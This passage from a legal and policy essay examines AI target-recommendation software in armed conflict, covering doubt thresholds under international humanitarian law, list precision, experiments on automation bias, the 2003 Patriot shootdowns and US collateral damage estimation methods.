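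For target recommendation software, starting from a presumption of civilian status is less strange than Nasu and Watts suggest. In the hypothetical city, 97% of residents are civilians, so the presumption matches the population, and the system's output has to overcome it. The revision changes the commander's starting presumption, but the manual does not specify how strongly the information must "indicate" that someone is a military objective, and a footnote warns against reading complex rules of evidence into the text. A 74% chance of being a fighter would count as an indication in the ordinary sense of the word.

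The Pentagon has since gutted its civilian harm programme. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that American forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since then, and that the backlash may lead the Pentagon to restore part of the programme.

### Attempts to set a threshold

Some scholars have tried to be more precise than the states. Corn, in *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component*, borrows from the American constitutional law on searches, which demands stronger grounds for greater intrusions. Schmitt and Schauss set out his four levels:

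- **Reasonable suspicion** is enough for the soldiers and equipment of a conventional enemy.
- **Probable cause** applies to objects that normally have a civilian use.
- **Preponderance of the evidence** applies to civilians who take a direct part in hostilities.
- **Something like clear and convincing proof** applies to unconventional targets outside an area of active hostilities.

Only "preponderance" has a customary numerical meaning, which is more than 50%. All three hypothetical lists would meet that standard, including the one on which more than a quarter of the names are civilians.

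The legal philosopher Adil Haque requires attackers to have at least a "reasonable belief" that a person is a lawful target. The evidence for that belief must clearly outweigh the evidence that the person is protected, and it must be weighty or reliable enough to justify forming a belief at all. The certainty he requires rises quickly as the target's military value falls. If a member of an armed group does only minor administrative work, Haque might require attackers to be nearly certain of his identity.

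Schmitt and Schauss refuse to name a threshold. They compare the value of the attack's intended effect, multiplied by the chance of achieving it, with the harm a mistake would do, multiplied by the chance of that harm. For an attack on a person, the chance that the strike kills him is usually the same whether he is a fighter or a civilian, so it drops out of the comparison. If his death would certainly have the intended effect, and *p* is the probability that he is a fighter, what remains is:

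value of removing the fighter × *p* > harm of killing a civilian × (1 − *p*)

On the 74% list, there are about 2.8 fighters for every civilian, so an attack on a typical name would satisfy the inequality unless the harm of killing a civilian is more than 2.8 times the value of removing a fighter. On the 90% list, the ratio is about 9.3. Alarmingly, if removing an insurgent leader is worth ten times the harm of killing a civilian, the inequality permits an attack on anyone with more than a 9% chance of being that leader. It is hard to see how Article 50 could deny such a person the benefit of the doubt.

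Schmitt and Schauss would not accept that calculation as a legal answer. They present the formula as a way of thinking, say nobody can measure the values in it, and agree that an attack may not rest on speculation. Neither they nor Corn nor Haque gives a percentage that would make a target lawful. Wolf uses many percentages, but only as illustrations.

Haque's approach and that of Schmitt and Schauss do agree that an attacker needs more certainty before killing a junior fighter than a commander, because the junior fighter is worth less militarily. This matters for long target lists. According to one of the officers Abraham interviewed, the Israeli army checked Lavender's junior suspects the least. That saved labour, but on either theory the law demands the most certainty for these targets.

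### Can a list's error rate justify an attack on one person?

If an attacker picks one man at random from a courtyard of 100 men, 90 of them fighters, he has a 90% chance of picking a fighter. Most people would still want to know something about that man before approving his death, such as whether he is carrying a weapon. The 90% figure comes from the makeup of the group, so it applies equally to each of the ten civilians. On this view, a target list's 90% precision does not by itself justify an attack, and every attack needs evidence about the person it will kill.

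The Protocol's wording supports this view, since the duty in Article 57 concerns the particular objectives about to be attacked. So does the ICRC's study of customary law, which warns that "one cannot automatically attack anyone who might appear dubious." Haque's requirement that evidence have enough weight also supports it. Two weeks of phone records may produce a high score that clearly favours membership and still be too little evidence to support a belief.

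A defender of the software would distinguish its list from the courtyard because the system flagged this man on evidence about him, namely whom he called and where he slept. The system relies on a generalisation about people who behave as he does, but a soldier who shoots at someone in enemy uniform also generalises from a sign. As Wolf explains, a combatant is a lawful target because he belongs to the enemy's armed forces, and the uniform is only a sign that he does. A law that banned inference from signs would therefore ban most attacks.

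This reply is right about inference in general, but it overstates the similarity between a uniform and a pattern of phone calls. An army gives its members uniforms to mark them out, and civilians have good reasons not to wear them. Displaced civilians, by contrast, often change phones and addresses. A uniform may be reliable enough to leave negligible doubt, but a set of weak signs can do so only if somebody has tested it on the population in question.

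The precision of the whole list can also be a poor estimate of the precision for people with a particular score. Suppose a list of 1,000 names consists of 800 people with high scores, 95% of whom are fighters, and 200 people just above the threshold, 70% of whom are fighters. The list is 90% correct. A commander who applies that figure to a name near the bottom will estimate the risk of a mistake at 10% when it is 30%. He needs at least the precision for people with similar scores.

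Perhaps the best use of a group rate is as a starting point. For a person on the 74% list, the starting odds of being a fighter are 2.8 to 1. Suppose an analyst then finds an informant's report of a kind that is five times as likely to exist for a fighter as for a civilian. The odds become about 14 to 1, or a probability of 93%. This calculation is valid only if the report is independent of the data behind the score. If the informant suspected the person because of the same phone calls that contributed to the score, the analyst has counted one piece of evidence twice.

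The dispute is easier to settle if the two duties are kept separate. A group's accuracy rate can bear on whether substantial doubt remains about a target, and it might be enough to resolve that doubt when it is high enough and nothing more can be learned in time. But a high rate does not mean the attacker has done everything feasible to verify the target. Even if 99% of the names on a list were correct, an officer with the time and means to check a name further would still have to do so, unless the military disadvantage of checking outweighed the benefit. That disadvantage is small when the attack can wait a day and the man's file is easy to get.

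### The comparison with human error

People also choose wrong targets. *Mistakes in War* (2024) recounts how American forces mistakenly struck a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, killing 42 staff and patients. The military disciplined 16 people and concluded that nobody had committed a war crime. In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners mistook it for another building.

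A critic who compares software with perfect judgement will always find it inadequate. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges arguments that condemn autonomous weapons because machines lack human understanding or compassion. He is writing about weapons that need no human decision, but the same assumption of human superiority can also appear in arguments about recommendation software. Wolf sees no inherent reason why software should produce more false positives than the people it assists.

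A fair test compares the software's error rate with that of the method it replaces, on the same suspects and with the same time and information. If the older method makes fewer mistakes, continuing to use it is a possible precaution, and the army has to show that the time or staff required makes it infeasible. The army may have to use the software if it makes fewer mistakes. Margulies (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites scholars, himself included, who hold that the duty of "constant care" for civilians includes efforts to use AI to give attack planners more information.

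An attack is not lawful just because the software that recommended the target makes fewer errors than the method it replaced. Suppose analysts working by hand misidentify 30% of suspects and the software misidentifies 20%. The software is the better choice, but a person on its list still has a one in five chance of being a civilian, and the army must still take any feasible step that would reduce that chance. If an analyst and the software together did better than either alone, the army could use both.

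### Where errors enter

Much of the legal debate is about how long the operator has to approve a recommendation, what he knows, and whether he trusts the machine too much. Wolf, a legal scholar, examines what armies can do before a name reaches the operator. He divides target verification into stages and uses press reports about Lavender and Where's Daddy? as illustrations, without assuming the reports are true.

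| Stage | How a civilian becomes a target | A precaution that does not depend on the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | The army treats a class of civilians as lawful targets | Correct the definition of the class |
| Choice of method | The army picks a method that errs more than an available alternative | Use the more accurate method |
| Choice of features | Civilians share the features that the system looks for | Measure the errors, find better features or raise the required score |
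| Classification | A fault gives a high score to somebody without those features | Repair the software or hardware |
| Identification and location | The army follows the wrong person or watches the wrong place | Use more reliable identifiers or demand a closer match |

Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies to every stage, because carelessness at one stage could undo the care taken at another. His example is an army that carefully establishes that a factory is a military objective, then orders its pilots to bomb from so high that they cannot tell it from similar civilian factories nearby. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a similarly broad view. It said that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly.

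Legal qualification can change the error rate, even though Wolf finds little sign that states want AI to do it. Many states, along with Schmitt and Schauss, regard any member of an organised armed group as a lawful target. The ICRC limits this to members with a continuous combat function. Suppose that 5,000 of the 27,000 fighters on the first hypothetical list are members who only cook or keep accounts. Under the ICRC's interpretation they count as civilians, and the precision of the list falls from 74% to 60%. Somebody therefore has to choose between these interpretations before a tester can score the list.

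Some features are facts that make a person a lawful target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group. Others are proxies, which tend to accompany those facts. Where fighters wear no uniform, a system may have to combine many weak proxies. Wolf imagines a case with ten proxies, in which 90% of the people who show all ten belong to the target class. For those who show nine, the figure might be 80% or 75%, depending on which proxy is missing. Some features count heavily against membership, such as being a woman if the group is all male.

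Requiring a person to show every feature excludes many real fighters. In another of Wolf's examples, 99% of the people who show the full set are targets, but half of all targets do not show it. Relaxing the requirement, like lowering a threshold, finds more targets but also flags more people who are not targets. Wolf would have the commander quantify both effects and ask whether a stricter requirement is feasible. The lives of everyone near the threshold depend on this decision, which the army makes before any operator sees a name.

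Proxies can also mislead when the army moves the system to a new area. If the fighters in the training data mostly belong to one ethnic group and the civilians to another, the software may learn to treat the fighters' ethnicity or style of dress as a sign of membership in the armed group. It will then flag too many civilians in a district where they share the fighters' ethnicity. Better training data or different features could prevent this, but an operator who sees one name at a time might never notice the pattern.

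Identification and location add further errors. In ordinary targeting, soldiers usually need either to recognise a member of a class or to find a particular person. A system that first lists people from data and later tracks them home has to do both. If 90% of the names are correct, tracking leads to the right person 90% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent, the person attacked will be a correctly listed fighter in only about 81% of attacks.

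Wolf's first practical recommendation is to measure the "rate of false positives", because without it nobody can tell how much a further precaution would help. He defines this rate as the share of non-targets whom the method classifies as targets, but some of his examples treat it as the share of proposed targets who were wrongly classified. For the second hypothetical system, the first rate is 0.3% and the second is about 10%. An army that reported the first rate as if it were the second could make its list look far more accurate than it is.

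His comparison of benefits should also account for the size of the list. He argues that halving the error rate does more good when 20% of classifications are wrong than when 1% are, which is true for lists of equal length. But going from 20% to 10% removes ten civilians from a list of 100 names, while going from 1% to 0.5% removes 150 from a list of 30,000. A long list with a low error rate may therefore justify more expensive precautions than a short one with a high rate.

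### Could a system be indiscriminate by nature?

Article 51 of the Protocol prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those that use a method or means that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. Wolf thinks a method of selecting targets might amount to an indiscriminate attack if its false-positive rate were extremely high and the operators did not correct it. He does not say how high the rate would have to be.

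States wrote the rule for weapons that miss their targets. With target recommendation software, a guided bomb can hit the man its crew aimed at, but he may be a civilian whom the software wrongly listed as a fighter. A government could argue that even a very inaccurate list leads only to attacks on specific people whom the attacker believes to be fighters. On this argument, mistakes about who they are would be failures of verification, to be judged attack by attack, and the software would raise no question under this rule.

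That argument gives too little weight to the words "military objective". An attacker who draws names from the telephone directory and strikes each house precisely has directed his attacks at specific places, but not at military objectives. Picking residents at random in the hypothetical city would give a precision of 3%. A system with no higher precision would be no better than the directory for directing attacks at military objectives, and it would be reasonable to call its use indiscriminate.

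Few real systems would be that bad. A system with a precision of 30% would be ten times better than chance, but most of the people it flagged would still be civilians. The law sets no threshold between 3% and 30%, though one may not be necessary. An attacker who knew that a list was 30% correct, and had no other evidence, would have to believe that each person on it was probably a civilian. The doubt rule already forbids attacking such a person, and it may also forbid attacks at much higher precision. The rule on indiscriminate weapons is therefore mostly a secondary safeguard.

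The phrase "by nature" is also difficult to apply to a classifier, whose precision can be 30% in one district and 90% in another with more fighters. Even where precision is low, analysts could use the names only as leads for an ordinary investigation. A reviewer can therefore hardly conclude that every use would be unlawful, unless the classifier's scores are almost unrelated to membership in every district.

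The rule fits better if the reviewer examines a method of warfare, as Klonowska would, because Article 51 covers methods as well as means. "Attack the people whom this software scores above 0.8 in this city, after this check" is a method, and a reviewer can estimate its precision. Wolf takes the same approach when he assesses a set of features together with the operators' success at catching errors. A reviewer might then approve the second hypothetical system for a city with 30,000 fighters but not for the same city with 10,000.

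A review must consider error even in a system far more accurate than a telephone directory used as a target list, because it has to identify unlawful uses, and these include attacking people whose status remains in substantial doubt. Buchan says technical experts must satisfy the reviewer that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, he suggests that the reviewer may have to restrict the system to stable and predictable environments, or refuse it if restrictions prove inadequate. For a target recommendation system, the reviewer would have to ask whether the checks the army actually expects to carry out can remove enough of the doubt that the list leaves. If they can't, there are grounds to refuse that use, even if every bomb would land where its crew aimed it.

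## Does a human check remove the machine's errors?

A human check makes a target list more accurate only if the checkers reject a larger share of the civilians on it than of the fighters. The table shows how different checks would change the first hypothetical list, which has 27,000 fighters and 9,700 civilians.

| What the checkers do | Fighters left | Civilians left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
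| Approve every name | 27,000 | 9,700 | about 74% |
| Reject 20% of the civilians and no fighters | 27,000 | 7,760 | about 78% |
| Reject 80% of the civilians and no fighters | 27,000 | 1,940 | about 93% |
| Reject 20% of all names at random | 21,600 | 7,760 | about 74% |

In the last row, the army could truthfully report that its analysts reject one in five recommendations. But a name that passes the check is no more likely to belong to a fighter than a name on the original list, and fewer civilians remain only because the list is shorter.

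The ratio of fighters to civilians after a check equals the ratio before it, multiplied by the share of fighters the checkers keep and divided by the share of civilians they keep. The unchecked list has about 2.8 fighters for every civilian. Checkers who keep every fighter and a fifth of the civilians raise that ratio to about 13.9, while checkers who keep 80% of both groups leave it unchanged. A high rejection rate is therefore weak evidence of a good check unless it is also known how many of the rejected people were civilians.

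### Wrong names and missing warnings

Researchers who study automation bias distinguish two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they act on a wrong recommendation, sometimes despite evidence against it. They make an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine did not prompt them. An analyst who approves an attack on a delivery driver because the software listed him as a courier for an armed group makes an error of commission. She makes an error of omission if her screen normally marks shelters and she doesn't look for one near the target because no mark appears.

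Overlooking a fighter whom the software did not list is also an error of omission, but it is less serious than overlooking the shelter, which can kill the people inside, because the army only loses a chance to attack.

An article on the defence website War on the Rocks (2026) describes a related problem, in which some options "never appear at all". A commander can compare every target on a ranked list and never consider sending a patrol to look first, because the software doesn't offer that choice. Approving or rejecting each target will not reveal the missing option. The article attributes the problem more to institutions that value speed over deliberation than to the software.

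Several conditions make these errors more likely. People defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education. People can also check a machine less carefully when it has a good record. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a review that found people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which recruiters given better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters given deliberately imperfect AI.

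Under time pressure and a heavy workload, an analyst is less able to open the file behind a name. These conditions probably increase errors of omission even more, since a hurried person will answer the question on the screen before looking for a problem nobody has raised. Commanders also have a career incentive to follow the software. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point points out that a commander who wrongly overrules it may look reckless, while one who follows it can say he used the most advanced tool available.

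### Experiments with soldiers and officer cadets

Recent experiments with military participants have found less automation bias than much of the legal literature assumes. In *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, July 2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a targeting decision-support system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine's advice even when it deserves trust.

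In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

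The result he describes concerns willingness to approve a strike, not the ability to spot a wrong target. Soldiers who distrust software might reject 20% of its proposals at random, as in the last row of the table. Detailed information may have helped participants judge the recommendation, or it may only have made them as willing to accept it from software as from an officer.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age who had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice presented as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and most could change their answer. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to verify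 the advice, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases and members of the public in 18.2%.

The cadets also switched more often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when they described it as still undergoing tests (4.6%). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps but do not claim to have proved it. The cadets also did better in practice rounds, with 77% correct against 52% for the public, but the gap in automation bias remained after controlling for practice scores.

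Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates distrust by a wide margin, because it counts people who kept their first answer when the AI was right, apparently including those whose first answer was already right. Only about half the trials can have contained correct advice, so the cadets' 44.4% of all trials would be nearly 90% of the trials with correct advice. Most of these cadets probably agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

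*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* describes an Australian experiment in which Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers 12 short films each. In each film, a stranger approached friendly troops with a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera, and the trainees had to decide whether to shoot. Some films carried correct or incorrect labels like those of object-recognition software, and others had none. The labels had no statistically significant effect on how often the trainees made the right decision, though a sample of 81 could miss a modest effect.

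The trainees could see the stranger for themselves, and Dobos and colleagues had warned them that labels might be wrong. An analyst checking a name on a target list rarely has evidence as direct as the sight of a man with a rifle, and most of what she knows about the named person comes from records.

### When people follow bad advice

People defer to a machine much more when they have little evidence of their own. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran two simulated drone missions, one with 135 participants and one online with 423. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, with a symbol on each image marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants identified the missing symbol from memory, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

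The robot's opinions were random, and it had introduced itself as fallible. Even so, when it disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. After the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second, which is below the 50% expected from guessing at random.

Participants retained some judgement. They were less likely to change a correct answer than a wrong one, and those who kept their answers had been more confident at the start. But Holbrook and colleagues designed the task to create uncertainty and say that it does not resemble real military procedures for identifying threats. Participants had only a fading memory to check the robot's advice against.

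The aircraft task that Kahn and colleagues gave the cadets comes from a larger survey experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants changed their answer after advice in 23% of cases. They were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice in harder rounds, and about 1.7 points more likely when the AI was described as well tested.

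Familiarity with AI had a larger effect, and people with some familiarity were the most likely to switch their answers after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 29%, compared with 19% among the least familiar and 22% among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. A short introductory course might therefore make an army's analysts more deferential to AI. However, the measure includes any change of answer, so part of the peak comes from people correctly accepting good advice.

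Experts can defer to a machine even when they have good evidence in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

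Unlike Holbrook's participants, the radiologists could study the image while they decided, so access to the evidence is not enough to ensure that a person catches the machine's errors. A mammogram needs interpretation, and ten good suggestions had given the radiologists a reason to doubt their own reading. Phone records also need interpretation, and the people checking a targeting program's recommendations may have come to trust it over months.

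### When a person and a machine do better together

Most research compares a person who has AI advice with a person who does not, and the advice usually helps. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations on average. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), by the same researchers, found a similar loss of 0.23 standard deviations for mostly older kinds of AI.

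According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, the earlier analysis also found that combining a person with an AI improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations where the person was better than the AI. Where the AI was better, the combination performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. A person who performs worse than the machine tends to overrule it when it is right.

These averages do not justify dropping the human check when an army's software outperforms its analysts. Most of these experiments measure overall performance, but in law, wrongly approving a civilian as a target is far worse than wrongly rejecting a fighter. A check that made the target list worse by overall measures could still save civilians, though the army might save more by raising the software's threshold for recommending a target.

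*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a preregistered experiment from November 2026, comes closest to the numbers in the hypothetical list, because its AI advice was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode 30.5% of all advice. They overrode only about 39% of the wrong advice, and they also overrode 28% of the right advice.

At those rates, a human check would remove about 3,800 civilians and 7,500 fighters from the hypothetical list. Precision would rise from 74% to about 77%. The list would lose more than a quarter of its genuine targets and still include about 5,900 civilians.

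Richer displays made participants trust the AI more but did not help them tell right advice from wrong. Between the first interface and the fourth, acceptance of right advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but rejection of wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Either pair of rates would leave the hypothetical list about 77% correct.

Explanations from a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, may not solve the problem either. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people used AI to predict strangers' incomes and whether offenders would commit another crime. Adding a language model's written analysis did not significantly change their accuracy or their reliance on the AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a trial in which access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although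 the model did well alone. The evidence is mixed, since Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave explanations.

Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when each handled different parts of a task, though they call this analysis exploratory. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right. On questions it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant, and people adopted its wrong answers more often than not. People who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answer did not show this imbalance.

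In a targeting unit, one analyst could work out who currently uses a phone without knowing whether the software had flagged its owner, so she would have no recommendation to defer to.

### Evidence the machine did not use

An analyst who cannot see the score will not be tempted to follow it, but she still needs evidence to judge by. Suppose 7,000 of the 9,700 civilians on the hypothetical list are there because their phone records resemble a fighter's, and the other 2,700 because of visible mistakes in the records, such as two men with the same name merged into one. An analyst who reads only those records can find at most the 2,700. The other 7,000 will look suspicious to her because she is looking at the same calls and journeys that led the software to list them.

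Even if she finds every visible mistake and rejects no fighters, precision rises only to about 79%. More time with the same file would not help her remove the other civilians. She needs a different kind of evidence, such as recent observation of each man or a report from someone who did not rely on his phone. Israel's army reportedly halved its requirement for this kind of evidence when the war in Gaza began.

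An informant's report adds little if it rests on the same phone calls the software used, and an analyst's judgement can lose its independence too. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors when they no longer had its help. An analyst who has spent months approving the software's proposals may have learned from them which signs identify a fighter.

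If analysts approve 95% of the names their software recommends, the army cannot tell from that rate alone whether the software is accurate or the analysts are repeating its reasoning from the same data.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented military case of automation bias is from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American air-defence units using the Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in that phase of the war, of which nine hit enemy missiles and two hit these aircraft.

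Hawley, a US Army researcher who helped investigate why the crews failed to stop the attacks, traces the failure to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the system could misclassify aircraft, but neither the software upgrades nor the crews' training dealt with this adequately. Training was mostly rote drills. The army tended to put inexperienced people in important positions, and Patriot's culture favoured "trusting the system without question".

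American commanders first barred crews from using the fully automatic mode, according to The National Interest's *Fact*. Hawley's team then recommended redesigning the operators' role so that soldiers made the firing decisions, and raising the crews' expertise. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, similarly called for more operator control and for training on confusing, surprising scenarios. The army developed new software to correct many of the problems, and Hawley's group evaluated human performance when the army tested it.

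Banning the automatic mode guaranteed that a person would take part in the decision, but a crew that trusts the system without question can still approve a wrong classification by hand. The later recommendations therefore dealt with training and expertise. Patriot crews had far less time than analysts who prepare planned strikes, so their failure does not show how often those analysts would make mistakes.

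Operators can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct output, which can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output.

### From the laboratory to a targeting cell

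None of these experiments reproduces a targeting cell, the group of analysts, planners and officers who prepare strikes, often with a legal adviser. Kahn and colleagues propose team experiments as future work.

A team might catch far more errors than one person. If two analysts each reject half of the wrongly listed civilians, and their mistakes are independent, only 2,425 of the 9,700 remain and precision rises to about 92%. But if both read the same file and overlook the same people, 4,850 remain and precision is only 85%. The second analyst may also check less carefully because she knows a colleague has already approved the name.

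A legal adviser adds less protection against mistaken identity than the job title suggests. She can judge whether it would be lawful to attack a man at home if he commands a rocket unit, but she usually depends on other people's intelligence work to establish that he does. She can still ask what evidence supports the identification, which may be the most useful question anyone in the targeting cell asks, provided the target file shows which findings came from software.

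Real analysts have some advantages over experimental participants. They often have hours to review a full file, and they know that a mistake can kill someone. But they also work long shifts for commanders who want targets, and sometimes they are angry. The officer who described a 20-second check was working in the weeks after the attack of 7 October, under conditions that a university experiment could not recreate.

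Most of these experiments also include far more wrong advice than an army would hope to find on a target list. About half of the advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong, as were 30% of the suggestions given to radiologists after the system had established its credibility. On a list that is 90% correct, an analyst may approve many names in a row and stop checking them before she reaches a civilian.

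The analyst may also never find out that she was wrong. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on teams of people and AI, reports that trust falls quickly after a failure and recovers slowly. This loss of trust can protect civilians only if somebody tells the analyst about the failure. Unless the army investigates the strike, its records may still list a dead civilian as a fighter. Holbrook's participants received no feedback either, so their artificial task resembled the real one in that respect.

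The experiments are evidence that the quality of a check varies greatly with who does it, what they can see and how the system has behaved before. The cadets' 8.3% and the much higher rates in Holbrook's experiments are therefore unreliable forecasts for any particular cell.

### The software and its users as one system

A legal review that examined only the software would reach the same conclusion for two armies that share it, even if one army's analysts removed 20% of the civilians wrongly listed as targets and the other's removed 80%.

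The review therefore has to assess the software together with the people who use it and the procedure they follow. Hawley took a similar view of Patriot from an engineering perspective, judging the reliability of the "total system (hardware plus crew)". Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* likewise rejects the belief that the main risks of military AI lie in the technology itself. Article 36 allows such a review because the checking procedure is part of the software's expected use.

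Before the first strike, a reviewer can examine the workload and evidence that an army gives its analysts. If each analyst gets several hundred names a day, and only the records that the software has already used, even a conscientious one will leave most of the civilians on the list. A government might object that such a review would judge soldiers' conduct, which is a matter for training and discipline. That is a fair objection to a review that tries to predict whether a particular officer will be careless, but the army chooses the workload and the evidence.

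A commander can weaken the human check without changing the software, so reviewers would have to make minimum checking procedures a condition of approving the system. Stating in the review file that a human approves every target would not be enough, because Patriot crews who trusted their system without question could also have met that requirement.

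## Does collateral damage estimation catch a wrong target?

Once analysts have approved a target, planners estimate how many civilians an attack on it would kill or injure. This procedure, collateral damage estimation, can stop an attack when nobody has identified the target, but it usually can't reveal that the target is the wrong man. It is therefore a poor safeguard against errors that the analysts missed, although a government might present it as one because it comes late in the preparation of a planned strike.

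The most detailed public account of the method is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to the American armed forces. Its successor is classified, according to the trade publication Defense Daily, so current practice may differ in detail. France's national targeting centre produced the French version, *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), which the armed forces' joint doctrine centre (CICDE) published. The French method is fully interoperable with the American and NATO ones. NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, refers staff to the American instruction.

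### Five questions

The Joint Chiefs of Staff reduce the method to five questions, which staff must answer before attacking any target:

1. Has somebody positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected buildings or hazards such as chemical stores within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would a different weapon, or a different way of using it, spare them and still accomplish the mission?
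4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive relative to the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

Analysts estimate collateral damage in up to five levels and stop as soon as the risk is low enough. At level 1, they draw a circle around the target with a radius wide enough for almost any conventional American weapon. If nothing civilian is inside the circle, the estimate is "low" and the commander may use any of those weapons. Otherwise, they go on to level 2, which assumes a guided weapon, and then to level 3, which uses the radius of one particular warhead. At these levels, a person standing in the open beyond the circle should have less than a 10% chance of a serious wound.

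At level 4, bombs generally have to explode underground or inside the target building, so that earth or walls absorb the fragments. The main remaining danger is that the blast collapses neighbouring buildings onto the people inside. If civilians are still within the radius, analysts move to level 5 and estimate casualties.

Each level adds restrictions on the weapon, the fuze or the direction of attack. In the French system, each level also requires a more senior officer to approve the strike. CICDE explains that the defence staff in Paris sets the acceptable risk to civilians, for example 0.1%, 1% or 10%. This risk stays constant through the first four levels but not at level 5, where whoever approves the strike must understand that it will harm civilians.

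### How the casualty figure is calculated

The arithmetic at level 5 is simple. For each building within the radius, the American analyst calculates:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The number of people comes from a table for the country or region, which gives separate day and night figures for places such as homes, schools and shops. The casualty factor is 1 if any of the building lies in the inner half of the radius and 0.25 if the blast reaches it only in the outer half.

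Suppose half of a two-storey block of flats lies within the radius, so 2,000 square feet of floor is affected, and part of it is close to the explosion. If the table gives five people per 1,000 square feet at night and two by day, the estimate is ten casualties at night and four by day. If all 2,000 square feet were in the outer half of the radius, the estimate would be three at night and one by day, after rounding up.

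The analyst then compares the result with the noncombatant casualty cutoff value, which the president or the defence secretary normally sets for an operation. With a cutoff of five, the strike on the block would be rated "low" with the restriction "day attack only". If both the day and night figures exceeded the cutoff, the estimate would be "high", and the decision would go to the defence secretary or the president unless they had delegated it.

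The cutoff determines who must approve an attack, but an attack below it is still illegal if the harm would be excessive. The cutoff was reportedly thirty in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In some later operations it was zero, so a commander needed higher approval if even one civilian casualty was expected. According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon removed the cutoff from its doctrine in 2018, so the 2015 text is out of date on this point.

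### What the estimate leaves out

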